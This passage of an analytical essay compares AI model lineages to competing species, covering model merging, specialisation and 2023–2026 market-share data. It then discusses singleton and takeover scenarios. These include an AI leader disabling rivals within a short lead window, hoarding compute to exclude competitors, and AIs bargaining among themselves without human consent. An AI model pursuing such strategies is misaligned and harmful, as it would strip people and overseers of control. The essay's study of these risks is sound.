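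At the highest resource supply, the resources for the simplest operations were enough to support all 3,000 programs, so learning a harder operation brought no benefit, and a single species, the fastest copier, took over.

The cap of 3,000 programs resembles a limit on chips. If simple paid work could keep every chip busy, AI lineages would gain little by learning rarer skills, and the lineage that did the simple work most cheaply might displace the rest. More demand for AI would then reduce variety among lineages, at least until there were enough chips to do all the simple work.

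### Fine-tuned branches and their costs

Fine-tuning can produce AI branches much faster than mutation produces them in bacteria. For example, a hospital and a bank can each train a copy of the same base model on their own records. But a large family tree doesn't necessarily contain many such branches. Laufer and colleagues counted 18 direct children of IBM's Granite 3.1, of which only five were fine-tuned and the rest were compressed copies.

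For branches to coexist, getting better at one job should usually make a model less competitive at another. Otherwise a single descendant could do both jobs well. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) measured this trade-off for methods that build several specialised parts from one trained model. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the best existing method lowered the average score on general tasks from 67.8 to 52.8. With Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, the best existing method lowered it only from 68.0 to 66.2.

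The loss of general ability from specialization therefore depends heavily on the model and the method, and developers are trying to eliminate it. The same paper proposes a design that preserves general ability better by sending general questions to a part of the model reserved for them. If this works well enough, one product could contain all the specialists, and the niches would no longer support separate lineages.

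### Limited credit for each example

Developers can also preserve variety deliberately. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes a merging method from the company Sakana AI that makes models compete for credit. The method starts with an archive of models. At each step it picks two, cuts both sets of weights at the same random point and blends the parts before and after the cut in opposite proportions. The merged model enters the archive if it beats the worst one there.

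Each training example has a fixed amount of credit, cⱼ, which the models share in proportion to their scores. If sᵢⱼ is model i's score on example j, its total credit is

Σⱼ cⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σₖ sₖⱼ

where the sum over k adds up the scores of all models in the archive. If an example is worth one credit and ten models solve it, each gets a tenth. A model that is the only one to solve it gets the whole credit, so ten unique solutions are worth as much as 100 that nine other models share. This is negative frequency dependence by design.

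Abrantes and colleagues used the method to merge two descendants of Llama-2-7b. One specialised in mathematics and the other in acting as an agent, which they tested in a simulated online shop. An ordinary genetic algorithm, which puts no limit on credit, served as one comparison:

| Model | Maths score | Shopping score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Agent specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
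| Merged, limited credit | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Merged, ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |

With the ordinary algorithm, the archive collapsed onto a single solution. Limited credit kept different models in the archive for longer, and the final model was better. The new method also pairs models with complementary strengths, but dropping that rule lowered the average score only to 63.0. Scores for merged models are averages over three runs.

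Even with limited credit, variety rose at first, then gradually declined as weaker models dropped out and the merged ones combined their parents' strengths. The aim was to produce one good model, and variety was useful mainly as a means to that. Whether the parents still have a niche afterwards depends on how much of their skill the merged model loses. Here it lost almost half of the maths specialist's score, so a customer with only maths problems would still prefer the specialist.

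A second experiment found no such drawback. Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators, one trained on Japanese prompts and three mainly on English ones. The merged model was better than all four parents at producing images to match Japanese captions. It also understood English, although the selection had used only Japanese. If most mergers turned out this way, they would remove the reason to keep separate branches.

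Merging AI models resembles interbreeding in Dieckmann and Doebeli's model, since both keep producing intermediates. Merging works poorly when the models have diverged too far from their common base. Abrantes and colleagues suspect that a model that can no longer merge with others will stop improving and die out, though they have not tested this. They also suggest that models could evolve into separate groups that merge only among themselves, like biological species. Merging would then no longer blend the groups together, but it also could not pass improvements between them.

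### When a new base model arrives

Branches must also survive newcomers that can do the work of both. For bacteria that feed on each other's waste, *Beware batch culture* treats this as the test of whether two types have become separate lineages. L and S passed this test, as no third strain replaced them in over 14,000 generations, according to *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*. In Avida, a new species occasionally displaced two existing ones at once, though the number of species often recovered later.

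In AI, the newcomer is usually a stronger base model, and it can threaten all the specialised descendants of an older one at once. *ELBench* (2026) compared nine models on educational tasks. Neither of the two education specialists came first on either part of the test, and general models had matched or passed them through ordinary updates within months of the specialists' release. On the scientific questions in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science specialists averaged 25.0%, although the comparison did not separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of size and training.

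Some specialists don't beat general models of the same generation. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart. In *MedMeta* (2026), Google's medical model MedGemma drew better conclusions than the general model Gemma when both relied on memory, but there was no significant difference when both could read source material. A specialist whose advantage comes from what it remembers can therefore lose that advantage when a general model has a good search tool.

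There are exceptions. *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model trained on exercise science beat a general model of the same size in all six areas tested, even after the general model was trained for those specific tasks. This shows that specialisation can improve performance, but not that the specialised model would still lead after the next base model is released.

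Dieckmann and Doebeli's equations give a rough idea of how much stronger a new base must be. Suppose the two branches sit 0.5 on either side of x₀ and a new generalist arrives at x₀. With σC at 0.4, it displaces both only if the environment could carry at least 964 of its instances, nearly twice the ancestor's 500. With σC at 0.8, the ancestor would still have branched, but a capacity of about 537 is enough, so a modest improvement can end the split. If the new base did all of the specialists' work as well as its own, a capacity of 500 would be enough, because the environment can carry only 441 of either specialist.

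A branch can last, then, only if it keeps much of its work after the new base appears. Low running costs can help, and *DBES* (2026) adds that specialised models make it easier to comply with an industry's rules on data and security. A specialist can have these advantages without being more capable than the new base. But they protect the old branch only if nobody can make a specialist from the new base that is as cheap to run and as compliant.

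A specialist model can often be recreated from a newer general model. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) advises political scientists to fine-tune the latest general model on their own data instead of building a new specialist model every few years. A hospital that does this keeps its training data and perhaps its product's name, but the weights change with every new base model, so the training recipe survives as a lineage and the old weights don't. S would have had a similar history if it had kept dying out and evolving again from L.

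The old weights themselves will last only where switching is expensive. For example, a regulator may have approved those weights for reading medical scans and would have to approve a descendant of the new base separately.

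## What do the models on the market from 2023 to 2026 show?

A product can stay on the market after its original weights are withdrawn, so the same sales record can show both survival and extinction, depending on whether we count versions, families or developers. A version is one set of weights, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A family is a series of versions sold under one name, such as Claude Sonnet. A developer, such as Anthropic, may sell several families.

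A lineage can spread while its developer serves a shrinking share of tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* reports that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, use of R1 and its sister model V3 on other companies' servers grew nearly 20-fold, while the share of tokens that DeepSeek itself served fell every month.

Evidence of stable coexistence would be a lineage that shrank to a small share and then grew again because it was rare, without having become better or cheaper in the meantime. The presence of several developers at once is not enough. Exclusion would look like a lineage that keeps losing share to its rivals until its absolute use also falls.

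### Leaders and laggards

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other developer sold a model as capable. During 2025 the gap between the top models shrank, and the best Chinese models almost caught up with the best American ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a 1 September 2026 ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which closed models held the first four places and open-weight models the next four. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much.

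Mozilla also cites the research group Epoch AI, which puts the average lag of open-weight models at about four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. On 1 September the gap was 5 points. The lag varies by task. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first in a website-building test, but Claude Fable 5 led it in professional office work by 92 Elo points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons.

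Individual models seldom stay on top for long. Demirer and colleagues found in December 2025 that the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had held only 20% of the market four months earlier, and that none of them had existed ten months earlier. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that models from Xiaomi and StepFun ranked third and fourth by tokens in the week to 11 October 2026. Eight weeks later, neither company had a model in the top ten listed in *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (刘, 2026).

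A developer can hold a lead longer than any of its models does. Mozilla reports that Google ranked first on OpenRouter by number of requests for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August 2026.

New developers also kept arriving. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 developers on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. Most of the newcomers published their models' weights, while the number of developers with closed models barely changed.

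### How quickly old versions disappear

A new version usually displaces its predecessor within weeks. The web hosting company Vercel runs a gateway through which customers send requests to many different models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had most of the gateway's Sonnet traffic by its first full month, although the older versions remained available. By July 2026, 81% of the gateway's tokens ran on models it had not offered six months earlier, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

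DeepSeek's models show the same pattern on OpenRouter. V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens in the week to 11 October. Two weeks later, a revised version, V4.1 Flash 1017, was ahead of it with 33.6 trillion (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). By late November, the revision had 65 trillion and the original had 15 trillion.

A higher price can stop a new version of a model from replacing the old one. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 at a higher price than Gemini 3.0 Flash. At the end of the month, the new version had 7% of the Flash family's tokens on Vercel's gateway and the old one had 90%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026).

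Counting organisations instead of tokens makes old versions look much more durable. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on data from more than a thousand companies that use Datadog's monitoring software. In March 2026, 22% of them still used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years before, and it appeared in more of the recorded requests than any other model. According to Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026), 7% of the teams on Vercel's gateway still used Gemini 2.5 Flash between August and November 2026. A company with one old program running on an old model counts as a user, even if it sends all its new work elsewhere.

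The developer can also retire a version that customers still want. By the time of Datadog's report, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Such a retirement reflects the developer's plans and is only indirect evidence about competition.

### Prices

Estimates of how much prices fell differ widely, depending on which models count as equivalent. Mozilla puts the fall for the cheapest model in GPT-4's class at about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Demirer and colleagues put it at about 1,000-fold for models that match the best of 2023, or at least tenfold a year. They also found that the average price paid per token hardly changed, because many customers kept moving to better models.

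Prices at any one time vary widely. DeepSeek V4 Flash came out in May 2026 at 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens, which Vercel estimated was between one twentieth and one fiftieth of the price of comparable Anthropic models. In July the average Anthropic token on Vercel's gateway cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from all other companies, so buyers still weren't treating all tokens as the same resource.

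### Who is winning depends on the measure

OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes 111 trillion of them to Chinese models, but counts only the six in the top nine. The three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion, and hundreds of smaller models, which the ranking does not sort by country, processed the other 80 trillion. The Chinese share was therefore between 53% and 91%.

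In the week to 6 December, four American developers received 46.9% of OpenRouter's text requests and four Chinese developers received 43.9%, according to 刘. Shares of requests differ from shares of tokens because one request can use a few hundred tokens or, when an agent works through a long task, hundreds of thousands.

Writing software to a given design is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, at 16.2% of the total. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model with the largest share, took 10.1% (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*).

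American developers are further ahead on Vercel's gateway, where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together took 94% of spending in April 2026. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that the four largest American developers took 95% in June and 89% in July, when their share dropped below 93% for the first time in eight months.

| Month in 2026 | DeepSeek, tokens | Anthropic, tokens | Anthropic, spending | Four open-weight developers, spending |
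|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Under 1% | 26% | 61% | Under 4% |
| May | 17% | 32% | 65% | Under 4% |
| June | 23% | 32% | 61% | Under 4% |
| July | About 25% | 30% | 65% | 8.6% |

Outside these two platforms, a different developer, OpenAI, leads. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed technology chiefs at large companies and found that OpenAI had about 56% of AI spending (*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*). OpenAI also reached 63% of Datadog's customers, more than any other developer. That share was down from 75% a year earlier, although the number of customers using OpenAI had more than doubled.

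Neither platform represents the whole market. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch easily among hundreds of models, so it probably overstates turnover. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) shows that its busiest applications in early 2025 were mostly programming assistants and chat with invented characters. Vercel's gateway serves teams that build web applications. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its spending figures don't reflect discounts. Vercel's open-weight figures also cover only four developers that run their own models, which leaves out Alibaba's Qwen. Neither dataset includes people who use ChatGPT directly or companies that buy straight from a developer.

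### How concentrated is the market?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If one developer has the whole market, H is 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by H gives the number of equally large developers that would produce the same concentration.

On Vercel's gateway in April 2026, Anthropic had 61% of spending, Google 21% and OpenAI 12%. The squares of these shares add up to 4,306, and the remaining 6% can add at most 36, so spending was about as concentrated as it would be among 2.3 equal developers. Token use was less concentrated, with Google at 38%, Anthropic at 26%, OpenAI at 13% and xAI at 10%. The squares of all the token shares add up to about 2,400 to 2,500, which is equivalent to roughly four equal developers.

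Three months later the two figures had moved further apart. DeepSeek's rise and Google's fall lowered the token index to between 1,800 and 2,000, equivalent to at least five developers of equal size. The spending index rose slightly, to at least 4,400, so competition narrowed a little by that measure while it spread when measured by tokens.

### How customers divide the work

Fradkin studied how new releases in early 2025 affected the use of other models on OpenRouter. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of the rival models he tracked did not visibly change. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and later Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of the comparison models lost much use. Fradkin concluded that customers see differences between the developers' models, and that some releases bring in new demand instead of taking it from rivals.

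The second conclusion needs care because daily use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion during Fradkin's three months of data. A rival whose use stayed flat would have lost four-fifths of its share, but a graph of its tokens would show no drop. Fradkin also warns that other events could coincide with a release, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was at first free but with limits on use.

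Customers seem to use different developers' models for different work. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. In 2025, more than 80% of Claude's use was for programming and technology, while role-play and casual chat often made up over two-thirds of DeepSeek's. Google's models were used for the widest range of work, including translation, science and law.

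These specialities have not been stable. In May 2026, when DeepSeek V4 arrived, DeepSeek processed 49% of the tokens that coding agents used on Vercel's gateway, though it earned only 4% of the money. This shows that a lineage known for chat could enter the programming market within a month. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek's old users changed their habits, because Vercel's customers differ from those in the OpenRouter study.

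Aubakirova and colleagues also described an "equilibrium" in which open-weight models had roughly 30% of tokens. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models. A share that holds steady for a few months may therefore not reflect a balance between competitors.

Many customers use several models at once, but this too is weaker evidence of separate niches than it looks. More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data use three or more models, and teams that send more than ten million requests a month through Vercel's gateway use 35 on average. But Demirer and colleagues found that, in data from Microsoft's cloud service, about half of firms used a single model in any given month of mid-2025, and most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their work. They think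 these other firms were mainly trying models out. These findings are compatible if large customers divide their work among models and small ones mostly experiment.

Customers have shown limited loyalty to models. Aubakirova and colleagues followed groups of users who first tried a model in the same month. The most loyal groups were early users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. About 40% of them were still active in the fifth month, which is an average loss of about 17% a month. Most later groups left faster. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that a model keeps users if it is the first to solve their problem, because those users then build their systems around it. But people who try a model in its first weeks may also just be keener.

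Customers who don't switch could protect a lineage while a rival is ahead, as the storage effect requires. With losses of 17% a month, that protection would run out fairly soon unless the developer released a better model.

### Has any lineage recovered from a small share?

DeepSeek comes closest. Its adoption among US companies that use Ramp, a corporate card provider, peaked at 0.3% in January 2025 and then fell to 0.1%, but in June 2026 it topped Ramp's list of trending software suppliers (The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026* (2026)). On OpenRouter, the only Chinese model in the top nine in late November 2025 was from MiniMax, but a year later DeepSeek held the first two places.

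DeepSeek grew from a low share against established rivals, as an invasion test requires, but it did so with new weights at a very low price. The developer recovered with an improved product, and nothing suggests that being rare helped it. Similarly, OpenAI's share of spending on Vercel's gateway tripled to 12% between March and April 2026, just after it released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Rarity alone does not seem to explain the changes in share on Vercel's gateway. Between April and July, Google, the largest developer by tokens, shrank from 38% to 11%, while DeepSeek, one of the smallest, grew from under 1% to about 25%. This resembles negative frequency dependence, in which being rare is an advantage, but MiniMax and xAI were small too, and both lost much of their share of coding work in May. The changes are also much too large and fast for drift among more than 200,000 teams.

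The temporary withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 was a better experiment, though an accidental one. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later when the US export-control directive took effect, and restored it on 1 July. Daily use on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine out of ten teams that used Fable 5 in July had not used it before. Anthropic's share of spending fell to 61% in June and returned to 65% in July.

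This shows that demand for Fable 5 outlasted the model's complete absence of nearly three weeks. It is weaker evidence about recovery from rarity, because the Claude lineage as a whole was never rare. Rivals also had little time to take Fable 5's place before it returned.

### Testing the rival explanations

Market growth explains part of the record. OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens in a week of November 2025 and 210 trillion in the same week of 2026, a 29-fold increase. Many lineages could therefore lose share and still grow. The leading American models processed 21.8 trillion tokens in the week to 13 September 2026 (Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026)) and 21.3 trillion in the week to 6 December. Because the total rose from 127 to 235 trillion, their share fell from 17% to 9%. The two lists of leading models may not cover the same number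 of models, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the early stage of exclusion described at the start.

Google's volume on Vercel's gateway shrank by about 29% in July 2026, even though the gateway's total volume rose by 59%, because Google's share dropped from 24.0% to 10.7%. Its share of personal-assistant work fell by more than half that month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. This looks like real displacement in one niche, but it is unclear whether it will continue, since Google had gained much of this volume only in April.

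The evidence for separate niches is strongest where mistakes matter most. On Vercel's gateway in April 2026, Anthropic received 87% of spending on back-office agents but only 26% of spending on consumer applications. Over the next two months, cheap models gained an enormous volume of tokens but little of the spending, which suggests that they were doing different work from the expensive models. The separation was less clear in July, when Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, won most of the new open-weight spending despite costing more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. If open-weight models keep moving upmarket, the niche for expensive models may turn out to be only a lead of a few months over open-weight ones.

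Market shares don't show whether a weak developer is surviving on investors' money or on contracts, cheap loans or cheap electricity from a government. Open-weight models allow a partial check, because independent companies also run them and have to pay for the chips. If many of these companies can match the developer's price for years, the price probably covers the cost of running the model, though it may not cover the cost of training it.

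On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level, according to Mozilla, and it still led OpenRouter in the autumn. So its position did not depend entirely on the earlier prices. This is only a partial check, because by then DeepSeek was selling newer models, and the higher prices may also have been below cost.

Exclusion may also need more time. Most tokens go to models less than six months old, so the period since GPT-4 covers only seven or eight generations of models. In the earlier example with monthly growth rates of 10% and 5%, the slower lineage would still have about 10% of the market at the end of that period.

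Each explanation predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Stable coexistence | A lineage grows faster as its share falls, with its quality and price unchanged |
| Separate niches | When a lineage goes offline, few of its customers' tasks go to rivals |
| A growing market | Once total demand stops growing, the weaker lineages shrink in absolute terms |
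| Investor subsidy | A developer that loses its funding raises prices or cuts research, and then shrinks |
| State support | A lineage declines when the support ends, even if private investors stay |
| Exclusion under way | The same lineage loses share across tasks and price levels, release after release |

On present evidence, new model versions routinely exclude older ones, usually from the same developer. Differences in task and price explain more of what has happened among developers than the other proposed explanations do, but those differences have been changing too fast to count as stable niches.

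To do better, researchers would need to follow the same customers across all the channels through which they buy AI, recording the prices they actually paid and the tasks they gave each model. To account for subsidies, they would also need developers' costs and sources of funding. Vercel could run one test with its existing records by tracing where the first users of Fable 5 sent their work after the model went offline on 12 June. The more of that work went to GPT or Gemini rather than to older Claude models, the more those lineages were competing with Claude for the same work.

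## Would coexisting lineages keep power divided?

Several developers have coexisted in the AI market since 2023, but the number of lineages is not a measure of how many people or institutions hold power over them. Suppose five lineages each do a fifth of all AI work, and one company owns four of them. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index then gives the equivalent of five equal competitors when calculated by lineage, but only about 1.5 when calculated by owner. Conversely, if ten governments each run their own copy of one open-weight model, there are ten holders of power despite there being only one lineage, provided that nobody has planted hidden instructions in the weights.

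Two developers that own rival lineages may also depend on the same cloud company for chips. A government can overrule them both, as the US government overruled Anthropic with its export-control directive of June 2026.

### The case for a single winner

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. In a multipolar world, several independent powers remain. A singleton can still contain many agents with goals of their own, so thousands of AI lineages could coexist inside one, as companies do inside a state.

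Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually. In one scenario, an agency gains a decisive lead in AI and uses it to stop everyone else from catching up. He saw advantages in a good singleton, which could end arms races and steer evolution away from terrible outcomes. But if a singleton goes bad, no neighbour is left to overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people an alternative.

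In *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, Langley, who writes online as ninjahawk, argues that a single winner is close to inevitable. The model adds self-improvement to Lotka–Volterra exclusion. An agent's capability S grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1 − β)

Growth is slower than exponential if β is above zero and exponential if β is zero. Langley assumes that β turns negative once S passes a threshold, after which growth keeps speeding up. Agents also divide resources according to their capability:

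share of agent i = Sᵢ^α / Σⱼ Sⱼ^α

A small lead then brings more resources, which speed up the leader's growth until it crosses the threshold first. In one comparison, the leader ended up 1.55 times as capable as its rival when there was no threshold, and 19 million times as capable when there was one.

This result depends on at least five assumptions: improvement accelerates, it has no upper limit, capability alone determines who gets resources, rivals can't copy the leader, and nobody intervenes.

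The evidence for acceleration is thin. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic on "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train the same model with, for example, a quarter of the computation. Because the gains multiply, finding one fourfold multiplier a year would raise efficiency exponentially. Growth would be faster than exponential only if such discoveries came increasingly often, which Anthropic believes could happen once Claude finds them on its own. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces from an OpenAI report shows that the median researcher there spent about $150 a day on coding agents in early July 2026 and about $600 by late August, but it doesn't measure research output.

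How far the leader pulls ahead depends heavily on whether capability has a ceiling. For example, two agents might have separate resources and both be past the threshold, with β at −0.3 and starting capabilities of 1.1 and 1. In the equation, the leader's capability becomes infinite after 3.24 units of time and the follower's after 3.33. Just before the leader's capability becomes infinite, the ratio between the two is enormous, but the follower is only 0.094 units of time behind, or 34 days if a unit is a year. If no agent can exceed a capability of 1,000, the follower is at about 510 when the leader reaches that limit, and reaches it 34 days later.

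Langley found a 1,103-fold gap in capability between agents with entirely separate resources, and concluded that separate niches don't prevent a singleton. But a large gap at one moment doesn't itself give the leader control over its rival, and it leads to a singleton only if the leader uses that moment to disable the rival or take its resources.

Nor does capability alone determine who gets resources, as Google's advertising revenue and the export rules on chips show.

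### Can a leader keep its lead?

Copying could also close the gap. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies accelerating growth to whole economies and treats copying as the main obstacle to a single winner. If all economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares stay constant. But suppose that an economy of initial size Y₀ grows according to

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

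where k is a constant. The larger economy then pulls ahead. A bloc that starts with 60% of world output has 86% by the time it has grown tenfold, and 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold. It has to start with more than half, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

The leading country would also have to keep its technology to itself. Its own companies would want to sell abroad, and buyers could distil its models or take its machines apart. Forethought thinks that only a large, well-coordinated effort could prevent this. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that leaks would become rare once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets.

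A single company would find it harder. In Forethought's example, the company first monopolises the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital. It then has to outgrow the rest of the world's $400 trillion before a rival catches up. If its capital doubled every month, that would take nine months. Forethought originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after human-level AI, though it later called faster doubling more plausible.

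### The case for many

Predictions of a single winner have a long history. In *How lumpy AI services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson recalls that Marx and Engels expected each industry to have one main monopolist, and these monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything.

Hanson has also described a future economy of "ems", software copies of human brains. He expects most of them to belong to a few hundred "clans", each made up of copies of one person, partly because people prefer to deal with types they know well. He thinks probably no clan would hold more than a third of the total, based on how the sizes of firms and cities vary today. He expects the second-largest clan to be about half the size of the largest, the third-largest about a third, and so on. On that pattern, the largest of 300 clans would have about 16% of the total. But the 13 largest would together have a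 majority, so power would stay divided only if they didn't act together.

Within a single product category, a few firms usually hold most of the market. Hanson infers that the economy as a whole is less concentrated because firms do badly when they handle too many categories at once. He concedes that firms might merge into a few giants if some new way of managing removed this limit. A general AI model might provide such a way of managing.

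Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, gives ecological reasons to expect many AIs. Returns to intelligence probably diminish, energy spent on one ability can't be spent on another, and each new type creates openings for others. Millidge also compares negative frequency dependence to coalition politics, in which everyone combines against whoever is winning, and notes that being stronger than any single rival is very different from being stronger than all of them together.

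The comparison is useful, but a virus spreads among common bacteria without anyone deciding it should, while a coalition has to notice the threat, agree on a response and keep its members from leaving the work to others. A coalition can also act earlier, before the leader becomes common.

Langley simulated coalitions and found that they changed which agent won but did not stop a single agent from winning. In one case, a coalition of eight agents received 88% of the resources, but each member got only 11%, while the lone leader got 12% and crossed the threshold first. This result follows from the simulation's assumptions that a coalition divides its resources equally and can do nothing except grow. A real coalition could put its resources into one project or deny the leader chips.

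Millidge also thinks a singleton could re-emerge. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to send a general, who might try to become pharaoh himself. An AI could instead send an exact copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Separate AIs might also merge into "super-minds", and if joining were always better for an AI than staying out, they could all end up in a single super-mind. Since nothing outside a singleton can break it up, Millidge expects one to become more likely over time.

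### What a short lead is worth in a conflict

Whether a lead of 34 days matters depends on how quickly the leader could disable its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work this out in *The Polarity Problem*. Let A be the time needed to prepare an attack, D the time needed to prepare a defence, and L the rival's lag. The leader attacks before the rival is ready if

A < L + D

If the defender lags the attacker by 34 days and needs 10 days to prepare a defence, the defence is ready after 44 days. An attack that takes 20 days to prepare therefore succeeds, and one that takes 60 comes too late. The time both sides need to become capable doesn't affect the outcome, because it delays them equally.

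Nobody knows these times for future AI, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. If the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 days and a defence 3 days, with modest uncertainty about each, they put the chance of a single winner at about 0.3%. If the lag averages 60 days and an attack 6 days, a single winner is almost certain.

Additional rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to defeat them all. If each attack has an independent 90% chance of success, the leader defeats one rival 90% of the time, five rivals 59% of the time and ten rivals 35% of the time. But if all ten rivals run the same open-weight model, a single attack may work on every one of them. Ten owners are then little safer than one, which is why having several unrelated lineages helps to keep power divided. An AI that isn't sure whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself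 than to attack.

### Organisms do not plan

The strongest objection to using ecology here is that the equations in earlier sections treat the supply of resources and the rules of competition as given. An AI developer, or an AI acting for itself, can try to change both, for instance by buying up resources that a rival needs.

Buying a scarce resource can be worthwhile even for an owner who has no use for it, if the purchase keeps a rival from competing. Suppose a leading company earns $10 billion a year alone. If a rival got enough chips to compete, the leader would earn $4 billion a year and the rival $3 billion. The rival would therefore pay at most $3 billion a year for the chips, while denying them to the rival is worth $6 billion a year to the leader, even if they sit idle. The leader could shut out a rival this way even when the coexistence inequality shows that the rival would have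 been able to survive.

If three separate suppliers could each equip such a rival, the leader would have to spend about $9 billion to outbid them all, which is more than exclusion is worth to it. This supports the advice in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to spread data centres and chip supply across democratic countries and keep frontier AI available to many parties.

The leader's other options affect lineages and owners differently:

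| What the leader does | Effect on lineages | Effect on independent owners |
|---|---|---|
| Buys up the compute | Rivals shrink or disappear | Fewer |
| Sabotages rivals | Rivals shrink or disappear | Fewer |
| Buys a rival company | Both lineages may keep running | One fewer |
| Combines its model with a rival's | One lineage may replace two | Depends on who controls the result |
| Agrees to share compute | Both lineages survive while the agreement holds | Unchanged, unless the parties act as a cartel |

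An agreement or a law can also preserve coexistence where competition would end it. If no owner may use more than 60% of the compute, the other 40% stays available to others, however good the leader's model is. In ecological terms, such a cap is a stabilizing mechanism. Antitrust law can have a similar effect when a court blocks a merger or breaks up a company. A treaty could do the same between countries if each could check how much compute the others were using.

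Such a rule has to limit the right unit, because several owners could run the same lineage under a limit on each owner's share, and one owner could run several lineages under a limit on each lineage's share. The rule also needs an enforcer stronger than the leader. A treaty organisation that could overrule every country and every AI would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though its members might govern it democratically.

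### Would rival AIs protect people?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would probably be safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome with a single AI. With many, about a tenth of the AIs will be on their side, and people may gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

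The argument depends on the AIs being independent. With 20 independent AIs, the chance that at least one shares human values is 88%. If all 20 descend from one base model and share its faults, the chance could be as low as 10%. One friendly AI among 20 might also be too weak to protect anybody. Lo and Zhao's condition for human survival likewise concerns the share of AIs that help people, regardless of how many lineages there are.

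Millidge adds that AIs with good values would have a strong reason to combine against a dangerous one, but expects cooperation mainly among agents of roughly equal power. If several AIs are about equally strong and all much stronger than people, they may keep agreements among themselves without needing human consent. Their conflicts could also harm people who take no part in them, a danger Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare to civilian casualties.

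### Could many competitors leave people no niche?

Competition among AIs could also displace people without any AI attacking them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI does the work instead, that income goes elsewhere, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

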